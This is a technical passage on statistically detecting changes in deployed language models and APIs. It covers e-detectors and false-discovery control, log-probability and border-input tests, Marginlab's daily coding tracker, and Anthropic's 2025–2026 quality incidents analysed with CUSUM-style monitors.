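Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 independent normal metrics for 400 observations, with an FDR limit of 5%. At observation 101, either 10 or 50 of the metrics shifted by half a standard deviation. The table shows the chance of any report when nothing changed, and the average number of observations after the change until a rule reported 80% of the changed metrics at the same time.

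| Rule | False report within 400 observations | Delay, 10 changed | Delay, 50 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH, threshold 800,000/r | 3.1% | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Same threshold of 800,000 for every metric | 3.1% | 103.8 | 112.0 |
| Separate alarms, threshold 8,000 | 97.0% | 61.3 | 67.9 |
| FDR limit at fixed times only | 5.9% | 77.1 | 68.3 |

The separate alarms are the fastest, but they almost always produce a false report. The two rules with the lowest false-alarm rates use the same e-detectors, so their delays differ only because e-d-BH uses lower thresholds when several metrics have strong evidence.

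In another comparison, monitoring stopped at the first report. A rule by Axel Gandy and F. D.-H. Lau limits the FDR at each fixed time. When nothing changed, its FDR was close to the 5% target at observations 100, 200 and 400, but 91% of runs had a false first report because the small error rate at each observation accumulated. Under e-d-BH, 2.7% of runs had a false first report. A version of the Gandy–Lau rule with a stricter level also kept false reports rare, but when 50 metrics changed, it took 38 to 39 observations to make its first report, compared with about 29 for e-d-BH.

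All the rules in these two comparisons used the true size of the shift, which an operator would not know, so their delays would probably be longer in practice. Bayesian rules did better when the simulated change-points followed the distribution those rules assumed. Methods that only raise a general alarm were also usually faster, because they can pool evidence across metrics, while identifying a particular metric requires evidence from that metric. For independent normal metrics, Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that no rule with the same limit on error over patience can have a worst-case delay much below log(1/α)/I when α is small, however many metrics change at once.

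In a further simulation with dependence, the metrics had heavy-tailed noise and a correlation of 0.5 with one another. The factors used only the sign of each value, with 1.5 for a positive value and 0.5 for a negative one, so a single huge outlier had little effect. The FDR stayed well below 5%. Sign factors are valid if each value is equally likely to be positive or negative given the history, but serial correlation breaks this condition. If half of each hour's value carries over to the next, an hour at 2 standard deviations above the mean makes the next value positive with probability 88%, and the expected factor rises from 1 to about 1.38.

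The only simulation with dependence over time used counts whose conditional mean was a constant plus 0.3 times the previous count. When nothing changed, e-d-BH had a false report at observation 200 in at most 0.07% of runs. The factors were exact conditional likelihood ratios from the true model, so the simulation supports the theory when its condition holds but provides little evidence about a deployed model whose conditional distribution is unknown.

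### Detectors without a preset baseline

The non-partitioned e-detectors of Saha and Ramdas, from July 2026, need neither a known baseline nor a ceiling. For every baseline in a chosen family, such as every possible refusal rate, the monitor adds up the evidence against that baseline from all possible starting times. It raises an alarm when the smallest of these sums reaches the threshold A. Because the family includes the true baseline, the smallest sum is never larger than the true baseline's sum, which is a valid e-detector, so the ARL is at least A.

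The method doesn't need a ceiling, but it assumes that the conditional mean stays at a fixed value, which can be unknown. For scores between 0 and 1, the proof holds under any dependence that meets this condition. A refusal rate that wanders between 2% and 4% violates it, and the monitor may flag that movement as a change.

Saha and Ramdas also give a version for serially dependent flags. It assumes that the chance of a flag depends only on whether the previous answer was flagged, and that the chances after a flagged and an unflagged answer are unknown but constant. The monitor compares the observed transitions between flagged and unflagged answers with every possible pair of chances. This version handles the Markov chain that Mousavi and Reynolds used for error flags, and the operator doesn't need to know the chain's parameters. It doesn't handle a rate that drifts with the mix of clients.

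In simulations with independent normal data and a threshold of 1,000, the version for shifts in the mean took 17.3 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation after 500 baseline observations. A competing method based on repeated confidence intervals took 28.5. For a shift of two standard deviations, the delays were 5.2 and 6.3 observations, respectively.

Learning the baseline still delays detection. With a threshold of 100,000 and about 3,500 earlier observations, a simplified, conservative version took a median of 314 observations to detect a rise from 30% to 50% in a yes-or-no score. A test given the original 30% rate took 153. The exact method also needs more computation per observation as the log gets longer, because the monitor has to keep every past starting time.

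Early changes may be impossible to detect. If the refusal rate rises soon after monitoring starts, nearly all the data come from the new rate, which the detector also allows as a baseline. Saha and Ramdas prove a limit on the chance of detection when a detector bounds its lifetime probability of a false alarm. If that bound is 0.1% and the rate rises from 2% to 10% after 50 requests, the chance of ever detecting the change is at most 47%. A company that launches a faulty update on the first day of monitoring would do better with a preset ceiling on the refusal rate.

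Another 2026 paper by Ramdas, on independent data, studies which changes are detectable at all when false alarms must be rare, and constructs a single e-detector that works for every threshold. These results have little bearing on correlated logs, but they show that requiring an e-detector's stronger protection against early false alarms does not in itself make changes undetectable.

### Choosing the ceiling and the bet

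The ceiling is the weakest part of the guarantee because data from a reference period cannot prove that it is high enough. Some rare history might make refusals more likely than any history in the data does. To test whether the ceiling is too low, the company can use the past values of all 40 metrics to forecast how likely each request is to be refused, then check how often the requests with the highest forecasts are refused. If 5.5% of them are, a ceiling of 4% is too low.

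A ceiling that rarely fails still limits false alarms. Over n observations, the chance of a false alarm is at most nα plus the chance that the conditional mean ever exceeds the ceiling. This is because the guarantee holds for a monitor that switches off just before the first violation, and the real monitor behaves identically until then.

The company can also set the ceiling by policy. If it decides that any refusal rate up to 4% is acceptable, an alarm that follows a spell at 6% is not false, even if such spells are normal for the traffic. Shin and colleagues took a similar approach with the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They defined poor performance as an average score difference of −1 or less per game and looked for an improvement to more than +1, choosing these limits for their meaning. They assumed only that no game's difference exceeded 80 points, so they did not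 have to model the distribution of scores. They set the ARL to at least 1,000 games, and the alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. For a safety metric with a clear tolerance, this seems the most convincing use of an e-detector. Setting a limit this way is less helpful for answer length, where no particular value is unacceptable and the operator mainly wants to know whether anything has changed.

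The size of the bet does not affect the false-alarm guarantee, but a bet that is too large can keep a monitor from detecting moderate changes. With a ceiling of 4%, the factors designed for a rise to 10% lose evidence on average whenever the new rate is below about 6.6%. They would detect a lasting rise to 6% only by luck, while the best bet for that rise would detect it in about 2,500 requests. A bet that is too small does less harm. The same factors detect a rise to 20% in about 87 requests, compared with 65 for the best bet.

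Averaging the e-detectors for several bets solves most of this problem. With bets designed for 6%, 10% and 20%, the average needs at most about 33 more requests than the best single bet to detect a rise to 10%, and about 240 more for a rise to 6%. Taking the largest of the three instead of the average would lose the guarantee. Shin and colleagues also describe a version that adds new bets as monitoring continues, so it can detect ever smaller changes. The number of bets only has to grow with the logarithm of the monitoring time. For independent scores with a fixed ceiling, *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* shows that an average over an infinite list of bets achieves the smallest possible delay to leading order.

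The best bet also depends on how much the scores vary. Saha and Ramdas tested a detector that averages over all bets, using a threshold of 100,000 and a mean that rose from a known 0.3 to 0.5. It detected the change after a median of 153 observations when every score was 0 or 1, but after 28 when the scores clustered around 0.5. If the company turns its judge's grades into pass-or-fail flags before monitoring them, it may therefore slow detection much more than a cautious ceiling would.

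## Fixed test prompts as a source of near-independent observations

An operator who finds the dependence in the logs too hard to model can instead send the model a fixed set of test prompts repeatedly, each time in a fresh session, to measure whether it has changed. The prompts stay the same, so the scores vary mainly because the model picks its words at random, which it does independently in each session.

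Fixed test prompts remove the dependence that comes from users. No test answer belongs to a longer conversation, follows a refusal or reflects the mix of clients at that hour. Tschisgale and Wulff gave GPT-4o the same physics problem every three hours, and their averages varied hardly more than averages of independent answers would, which suggests that such data can be close to independent.

Test answers from the same hour still share servers, hardware and often a judge. A server processes requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the rounding in the model's calculations. If 100 answers from the same hour have a correlation of only 0.01 with one another, the variance of their average is 1 + 99 × 0.01, or about 2, times what it would be if they were independent. If the server's state lasts for several hours, the hourly averages are also serially correlated.

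Test prompts cannot detect a change in what users ask. They detect a change in the model only if it affects the answers to those prompts, so a set of short English questions may miss a fault that appears only in long conversations or after a call to a search tool. Each observation also costs money, so much of the research is about getting more evidence per token.

### Tracking log probabilities

Before a language model outputs a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities along with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them to test whether a model has changed between two periods:

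1. Send the single letter "x" N times in each period, and request one token of output.
2. Average each token's log probability over the N answers in each period. If a token is missing from an answer's list, use the lowest value on that list.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens. The result is the statistic S.
4. Shuffle the 2N answers between the periods many times and recalculate S. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as in the real data.

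To measure the test's sensitivity, they built TinyChange, a benchmark that produces 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, removing some of its weights or adding noise to them. The smallest fine-tuning change is a single training step on one example. They applied the benchmark to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and used N = 10. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen comparison with an altered model has a higher statistic than a comparison of the original model with itself; guessing gives 0.5. The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices, but a full comparison needs 20 answers to each prompt.

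| Test | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The overall advantage over the algebra questions is uncertain because the two intervals overlap a great deal, but the difference in cost is very large. The method's main limitation is that it needs log probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the 710 endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.) The benchmark also leaves out slow changes in server state. Each sample came from a freshly shuffled batch of test prompts and random user requests, so the noise in one sample was nearly independent of the noise in the next.

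Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 endpoints from ten providers once an hour for more than four months. Some endpoints were available for only part of that time, so the total was 42.8 endpoint-years. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint-year. Fireworks had 2.2 per endpoint-year, and OpenAI had none in 6.9 endpoint-years. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same.

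Nobody has confirmed how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 were probably duplicates, because they also appeared on the paid versions of the same endpoints. In another case, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it converts tokens to text.

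### Overlapping windows

Every hour, the monitor calculated S from the latest 24 answers and the 24 before them. Instead of using the p-values, it reported a change when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean. It calculated both the mean and the standard deviation over 100 values.

Consecutive values of S share almost all their data. If the hourly log probabilities are independent, the difference between the two window averages for one token has a correlation of 15/16, or 0.94, with the same difference an hour later. The correlation falls to zero at a lag of 16 hours and to −0.5 at 24 hours, when the later window of the first comparison is the earlier window of the second. Two comparisons must be at least 48 hours apart to have no data in common.

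Because S uses absolute differences, its correlation from one hour to the next is a little lower, about 0.85 for normally distributed data. With that much overlap, 100 consecutive values estimate the mean of S about as precisely as seven independent values would. The running mean and standard deviation are therefore much noisier than they would be with 100 independent values.

The limit of 12 standard deviations leaves a wide margin for this noise, but it does not correspond to any particular false-alarm rate. If S were normally distributed with a known mean and standard deviation, it would practically never reach the limit by chance. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, only guarantees that S exceeds the limit in at most 0.7% of hours. The study covers about 375,000 endpoint-hours, so this bound allows about 2,600 hours above the limit. The true number is probably far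 closer to zero, but it depends on how often a server produces extreme values.

Requiring S to be above 1.0 makes the monitor much less sensitive than the test. An average difference of 1.0 in log probability means that a typical token's probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. In the benchmark, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but the monitor would miss most changes that small, so there may have been many more than 37 changes.

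Because successive comparisons overlap, S also rises gradually after a change, by 1/24 of its full height each hour, and these rising values can inflate the running standard deviation. Suppose the change is so large that the noise is negligible, and the 100 reference values run up to the previous hour. S is then more than 12 standard deviations above their mean only during the first three hours, when it has reached at most an eighth of its full height. At its peak, it is only 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. The reference values should therefore end before the two windows under comparison begin. A monitor must also treat a long run of hours above the limit as one alarm, since a single change affects up to 48 successive comparisons.

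The permutation test could limit false alarms under continuous monitoring. If every hourly p-value is valid, the chance of at least one false alarm is no more than the sum of the hourly false-alarm probabilities, however much the windows overlap. To keep that chance to 5% over a year, the monitor would raise an alarm only when the p-value is at most 0.05/8,760, or about 1 in 175,000. This requires at least 175,000 shuffles an hour, which takes little compute for such small samples. But the p-values are valid only if all orderings of the 48 answers are equally likely. A server state that lasts for hours violates this condition, and in Song's simulations serial correlation gave a shuffling test far too many false alarms.

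### Prompts with two equally likely answers

Most providers do not return log probabilities, but an operator can get similar sensitivity from the answers alone by choosing the right prompts. At temperature 0, a model should always output its most likely token. If two tokens are tied for most likely, the output varies between them, and almost any change to the model breaks the tie. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call such prompts border inputs in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* and use them in their method, B3IT.

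A model converts each token's score, or logit, into a probability, and the temperature τ controls how strongly it favours the likelier token. If two tokens are tied and a change to the model gives one a small logit advantage ε, that token's probability rises from 0.5 by about ε/(4τ). A single yes-or-no answer has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the signal is about ε/(2τ) standard deviations, which grows without limit as τ approaches zero. If one token is clearly ahead, the signal from a small change disappears as τ falls.

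To find border inputs, B3IT sends many short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then collects 50 reference answers to each of five such prompts, and three new answers to each prompt at every later test. Of 131 commercial endpoints, 78% had at least one border input. On TinyChange, B3IT had an AUC of 0.9 with hourly tests that cost $2.20 a year. The best competitor that also uses only the answers had an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

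The paper's error bounds apply to one comparison of independent answers. The simplest version of the test reports a change if a token appears in only one of the two sets of answers. If two tokens are equally likely, three new answers are all the same with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%, so this version would report a change in a quarter of comparisons even when nothing has changed. B3IT therefore measures the distance between the old and new answers and averages it over the five prompts. When the reference answers split evenly, this average reaches 0.5 only if the three new answers to each prompt are identical, which has a probability of 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

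Independence is harder to justify here than for ordinary test prompts. At temperature 0 the model does not pick words at random, so answers must vary because of rounding and the state of the servers. Three requests sent close together may well reach the servers in the same state. If their answers have a correlation of 0.5, all three agree with probability 62.5%, compared with 25% if they were independent, and the chance that this happens for all five prompts rises from 0.1% to about 10%. The operator can reduce this risk by spreading the requests over the day.

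Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for an equally long period. This rule makes a false alarm from a single odd day very unlikely, but it delays detection by at least four days. They found eight changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them: on 29 January, the provider began redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

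The rule may have missed others. If a tie breaks toward one of the two original tokens, the expected distance is about 0.5, which is the limit. The distance is likely to stay above the limit for four days only if the break is toward the tokens that were rarer in the reference answers, or if new tokens appear.

### Comparing thousands of texts

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, compare the style of whole texts instead of single tokens. They had five OpenAI models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, 22,000 texts per model, and measured features such as word count, sentiment and variety of vocabulary. For each feature, a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest difference between the two samples in the share of texts below any given value. They combine the tests across features with the union bound.

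Generating so many texts takes time, so the model might change partway through. Dima and colleagues therefore mixed texts from two successive OpenAI models and looked for the smallest difference in the mixing proportions that the test could detect. With 22,000 texts, the combined test always detected a difference of 3 percentage points and never detected one of 2. Word count alone, one of the simplest features, detected a 2-point difference in 84% of comparisons.

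Such a sharp boundary is misleading because each model had written only 22,000 texts in total. Two mixtures of 22,000 that differed by 2 points therefore had to share nearly all their texts, which left almost no sampling noise between them. An operator who compares new texts with old ones would see the chance of detection fall gradually and would sometimes get false alarms.

The same approach detected a subtle manipulation of the prompt, even though the individual outputs looked normal. Dima and colleagues added a line to Llama 3's instructions telling the model to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever". In 3,000 book reviews, the average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. A version with "the brightest and happiest" also lowered it, to 0.48.

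This test controls the false-alarm rate of a single comparison. If the operator repeats it every day at the 5% level with two fresh samples, a false alarm occurs about once every 20 days. Reusing one reference sample for all comparisons saves money but makes the results dependent. When the reference sample is as large as each new sample, the differences on any two days have a correlation of 0.5, no matter how far apart the days are, and an unrepresentative reference sample can cause false alarms indefinitely. In B3IT, which uses 50 reference answers and three new ones, the correlation is only 0.06.

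Large samples are also expensive. The 22,000 texts from the newest OpenAI model contained about 6.2 million tokens. At the GPT-4.1 price of $12 per million output tokens, one such sample would cost about $75, and daily tests would cost more than $27,000 a year.

### Marginlab's daily coding test

Marginlab runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on about 50 programming tasks every day and publishes the share it solves. The tasks come from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of realistic software problems. In early 2026, the pass rate over 30 days was 54%, against a baseline of 58%. A post on frontpage, a site that mirrors the forum Hacker News, described the drop as statistically significant.

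According to the method statement quoted on Hacker News, Marginlab treats each result as a Bernoulli variable, a coin toss with a fixed chance of success. It calculates 95% intervals for the daily, weekly and monthly pass rates and reports a significant difference in any of them. With a pass rate of 58%, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42/50), or 7.0 percentage points, for 50 independent results and 1.3 points for the 1,500 results of a full month. The drop is then 3.1 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than once in 500 comparisons.

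One commenter objected that this treats the baseline as exact. If the baseline also comes from 1,500 results, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points and the drop is only 2.2 standard errors. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports thresholds for a later version of the tracker that point to the same problem. They are 13.8 points for a day's 50 results, 4.8 for a week's 350 and 2.3 for a month's 1,400. For a pass rate near 55%, the simple binomial formula gives 13.8, 5.2 and 2.6, so the weekly and monthly thresholds are slightly too low even if the baseline is exact.

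Events that affect a whole day's results add more uncertainty. A co-author of the original SWE-bench benchmark pointed out on the forum that overloaded servers can cause much of the variation. Suppose such events make the true pass rate vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 5 points. The table adds this variation to the error in the baseline, first assuming that days are independent and then that half of each day's deviation carries over to the next.

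| Assumptions | Standard error (points) | Size of the drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent results, exact baseline | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Baseline estimated from 1,500 results | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Also daily shocks of 5 points | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Also half of each shock carries over | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The size of these shocks is a guess, but a modest one, because shocks of 5 points correspond to a correlation of only 0.01 between results from the same day. Whether they count as noise depends on the purpose of the tracker. Another commenter argued that such a tracker should measure declines caused by overloaded servers. An operator who agrees would still want to distinguish a few bad days from a lasting change.

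Repeating the same tasks reduces the standard error. Suppose that 24 of the 50 tasks always succeed, 16 always fail and 10 succeed half the time. The average is still 58%, but only the last 10 tasks contribute randomness, so the daily standard error is 3.2 points instead of 7.0. Without daily shocks and with an exact baseline, a 4-point drop in the monthly average would be about seven standard errors.

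That would be overwhelming evidence of a change on these 50 tasks, but not of a general decline in coding ability. Two tasks that the model used to pass every day and now fails every day are enough to produce the whole drop. Two changes among 50 tasks amount to only 1.4 standard errors when used to estimate the change across all the tasks that the 50 represent. Per-task results would show whether a few tasks account for the drop.

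Checking the results every day weakens the claim further. At the 5% level, 30 independent daily results have a 79% chance of producing at least one false signal. The 30-day average changes slowly, because consecutive averages share 29 of their 30 days, but even 12 non-overlapping monthly averages have a 46% chance of producing one. Checking the average every day for a year raises this to more than 80%. To limit the chance of a false signal to 5% over 30 days of checks at all three horizons, the union bound requires 3.45 standard errors. The drop is smaller than that even under the most favourable assumptions for independent results.

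The reported drop is at best weak evidence of a real decline, unless the per-task results have much less random variation than the coin-toss model assumes. Even a real drop might not come from the model, because Claude Code's instructions and tools also change between versions.

The benchmark's co-author recommended 300 tasks and five to ten runs a day. If those 1,500 to 3,000 results were independent, the daily standard error would be about 1 point. Marginlab's developer said on Hacker News that the existing 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day at the normal API price, so the larger test would cost roughly $3,000 to $9,000 a day. Adding tasks would not reduce the error from shocks that last all day, though running the test at several times of day would average out shorter ones.

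### A sequential test for daily results

None of these monitors accumulates evidence as a sequential method would. The log-probability study mentions CUSUM only as something to explore. But a sequential method would suit the daily coding results well, because the tasks are fixed and the operator can measure the baseline.

If the pass rate falls from 58% to 54%, the failure rate rises from 42% to 46%, and each independent result provides 0.0033 of evidence on average, for a total of 0.16 a day. With an ARL of at least a year, a CUSUM would take about (log 365)/0.16, or 36 days, to detect the drop. The CUSUM is no faster than the 30-day average, but its false-alarm guarantee already accounts for checking every day.

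Daily shocks would break this guarantee. Several early failures in a day would make the remaining tasks more likely to fail, so the product of the 50 likelihood ratios would have an expected value above one. An evidence factor based on the whole day's failure rate, Xₜ, avoids this problem. Xₜ/0.42 has an expected value of at most one whenever the expected failure rate, given all earlier days, is at most 42%, even if results from the same day are correlated. This factor is the largest bet that the e-detector for bounded scores allows, and it would take about 75 days to detect the same drop.

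The ceiling has to be higher if bad days tend to follow one another or the baseline is uncertain. With a ceiling of 44%, a test of 50 tasks a day would take about 180 days to detect a rise in the failure rate to 46%, and about 25 days to detect a severe rise to 56%. At this test size, a guarantee that holds under this much dependence is therefore practical only for detecting large increases in the failure rate.

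## Production monitoring: known failures and moving baselines

In 2025 and 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained about worse answers for weeks before the company found the causes. Its tests had mostly shown nothing unusual. Anthropic later published reports on both episodes, with enough dates and figures to estimate what a sequential detector could have done.

### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

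Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in time. One was a routing error that began on 5 August and initially sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests over its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Once a request was misrouted, later messages in the same conversation usually went to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than others. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one misrouted message.

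The other two bugs came with updates on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's options. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests that either bug affected.

According to a fuller Chinese translation of the report (Anthropic, 2026), users started complaining in early August, but the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent, and fixed the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after it began. On 12 September, the company announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the root causes.

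Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A coding agent may make a syntax error, correct it a minute later and still pass the test. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers.

### Three product changes in 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, attributes them to three changes in the software around the model:

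- On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which affects how long the model thinks, from high to medium.
- On 26 March, it released an update that was supposed to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion happened again at every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April, it added a length limit to the system prompt, the standing instructions for every session. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless a task needed more.

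Anthropic gave no percentages for the traffic affected. Most users kept the medium default, the deletion bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and the length limit applied across Claude Code.

At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' own use of the product reproduced the problems. The deletion bug had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding its cause took more than a week. Several weeks of testing had shown no sign of harm from the length limit. Engineers later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

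| Fault | Start | Requests affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
| Wrong characters and syntax errors | 25 August 2025 | Unknown share, three models | 2 September |
| Likeliest word removed | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Unknown share, one model confirmed | 4 to 12 September |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | Users who kept the default | 7 April |
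| Reasoning deleted at every turn | 26 March 2026 | Sessions idle for over an hour | 10 April |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April 2026 | Claude Code sessions on three models | 20 April |

A detector would have made little difference to the change in reasoning effort, because Anthropic's tests had already shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort. The company accepted this in exchange for speed, misjudging what users wanted.

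### Detecting a three-point drop

The length limit is a better test case. Suppose it lowered the pass rate on a set of coding tasks from 60% to 57%. Each independent result then provides about 0.00186 nats of evidence. For an ARL of 10,000 tasks, the formula gives a detection delay of log(10,000)/0.00186, or about 4,950 tasks. If correlation between results triples the long-run variance, the delay also triples, to about 15,000 tasks.

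For a shift this small, the formula greatly overestimates the delay. The drop is only 0.06 standard deviations of a single result, and Siegmund's approximation gives much shorter delays:

| ARL (tasks) | Long-run variance ratio | Delay formula | Siegmund's approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 4,950 | 1,160 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 14,850 | 2,170 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 7,430 | 3,490 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 22,300 | 8,720 |

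The length limit was in place for four days. Anthropic would have needed about 290 independent results a day to detect the drop in that time with an ARL of 10,000 tasks, which would have meant a false alarm about every five weeks. An ARL of a million tasks would have required about 870 results a day, with about three years between false alarms. At the prices Marginlab's developer quoted for its daily coding test, 870 tasks would cost roughly $1,700 to $2,600 a day, which a large AI company can easily afford.

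These figures apply only if the 3% drop means three percentage points. If it means 3% of the original score, the pass rate falls only to 58.2%, and the delay at an ARL of a million rises from 3,490 tasks to about 8,200. The figures also apply only to tasks like the ones on which the drop appeared. Only one of the broader evaluations showed the drop, and according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), it wasn't detected earlier because the test suite was too narrow.

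Since Anthropic knew when it would change the prompt, it could also have compared the old and new versions before release. With 500 independent tasks per version and pass rates near 60%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of 3.1 points, so a three-point drop would look like noise. An 80% chance of detecting that drop at the one-sided 5% level would require about 3,300 tasks per version, or fewer if both versions were given the same tasks.

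A more specific metric can reveal a bug much sooner than a pass rate. Suppose one English answer in 100,000 normally contains Thai characters, and a bug raises this to one in 1,000. At 2,000 requests an hour and an ARL of 10,000 hours, a CUSUM on the rate of such answers would detect the change after about 4,600 requests, or a little over two hours. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process, but such a metric only helps if an operator thinks of it before the bug occurs.

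Some faults may not need a statistical test. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests for the word-selection bug. A unit test checks one piece of code against a known correct answer, so it has no sampling noise. However, this bug appeared only for some batch sizes and model configurations, and could depend on whether debugging tools were on, so a unit test would have caught it only if run under conditions that triggered the bug.

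Logs of the model's behaviour may also contain stronger evidence than its pass rate. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls and found that the model had shifted from researching before it edited code to editing first. A company could continuously monitor the ratio of file reads to edits. However, the audit came after the complaints, and a revealing metric is much easier to choose once people have described the problem.

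### Faults that affect few requests

The routing error shows how an overall average can hide a severe fault. Suppose 4% of normal answers and 20% of misrouted answers have an error flag. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall flag rate rises from 4% to 4.13%. At 2,000 requests an hour and an ARL of 10,000 hours, a CUSUM designed for this shift takes about five days to detect it. When 16% of requests are misrouted, the rate rises to 6.6%, and detection takes about an hour.

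Halving the affected share halves the shift in the average, which makes the delay up to four times as long. Five days is also an optimistic estimate, because ordinary changes in the mix of clients can easily move the flag rate by 0.13 points.

Suppose the company instead monitors 125 equal-sized groups of servers separately, and all the misrouted requests form one group. That group receives only 16 requests an hour, but its flag rate rises from 4% to 20%. Its monitor needs about 95 requests, or six hours, to detect the change.

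In this example, splitting the traffic does not require a higher threshold. Each request belongs to one group and updates only that group's Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. Before a change, the sum of the 125 statistics therefore grows by one per request on average, as a single statistic for all requests would. In both cases, a threshold of 20 million guarantees an ARL of 20 million requests.

The threshold rises when the company splits the same requests in several ways, such as by server, language and software version. With ten ways of splitting them and 40 metrics, the sum grows by up to 400 per request, so the log threshold rises from 16.8 to 22.8 and delays become about a third longer. This increase is small compared with the time saved when splitting the requests reduces a delay from days to hours.

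Estimating all the baselines is a bigger problem. A group with 16 requests an hour produces about 10,800 answers in four weeks, so the standard error of its flag rate is 0.19 points even if the answers are independent. For all requests together, it is 0.017 points. Small groups can also have stronger serial correlation, because fewer requests from other people come between the turns of a conversation.

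A fault that affects everyone is harder to detect in separate groups. If the flag rate rises from 4% to 6% everywhere, a monitor for all requests detects the change in less than two hours, while a typical group's monitor takes about ten days. The company should therefore keep the overall monitor as well. It also has to record the attribute that distinguishes the affected requests. Before the deletion bug, few operators would have thought to separate sessions that had been idle for over an hour.

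Overlapping changes can cancel out in an average. Anthropic introduced the prompt's length limit on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. If the new model raised the pass rate by three points and the limit lowered it by three, the overall rate would not move. Testing the new model with and without the limit could separate the two effects, unlike comparing pass rates before and after that day.

Overlap can also mislead an operator about when a problem began. A CUSUM run on complaints in August 2025 would probably have dated the problem to 29 August, when complaints jumped, and led engineers to the load-balancing change. Reversing that change would have reduced misrouted requests but left the original bug from 5 August in place.

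### Fixed and rolling baselines

A fixed baseline comes from one reference period and stays the same until the operator replaces it, so it eventually goes out of date when users or their tasks change. A rolling baseline updates continuously and uses only recent data, such as the last 200 hours, so it adapts to these changes but also to faults.

Helm and colleagues compared fixed and rolling baselines in the agent simulation described earlier. They reduced the differences in the agents' answers between time steps to one number per step, and raised an alarm when that number was more than three standard deviations from the baseline mean. The fixed baseline, set from steps 100 to 300, caused the repeated false alarms mentioned earlier because the number later drifted below the lower limit. With a rolling baseline from the previous 200 steps, the number stayed mostly within the limits.

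Helm and colleagues fitted the embedding, which turns the answers into coordinates, on the whole series at once, so the value at each step also depended on later answers and the comparison was not fully online. A live monitor would have to fix the embedding in advance or refit it as data arrive, which could change the false-alarm rate under either baseline.

For independent, normally distributed values, their formula gives a 200-step rolling baseline a false-alarm probability of 0.31% per step, or about one false alarm every 320 steps. Serial correlation can raise this rate even though the baseline adapts. If 99% of each deviation carries over to the next step, a metric with an overall standard deviation of 1 typically has a standard deviation of only 0.66 within a window. The next value typically differs from the window's mean by 0.84, so it falls outside the limits in about 2% of steps.

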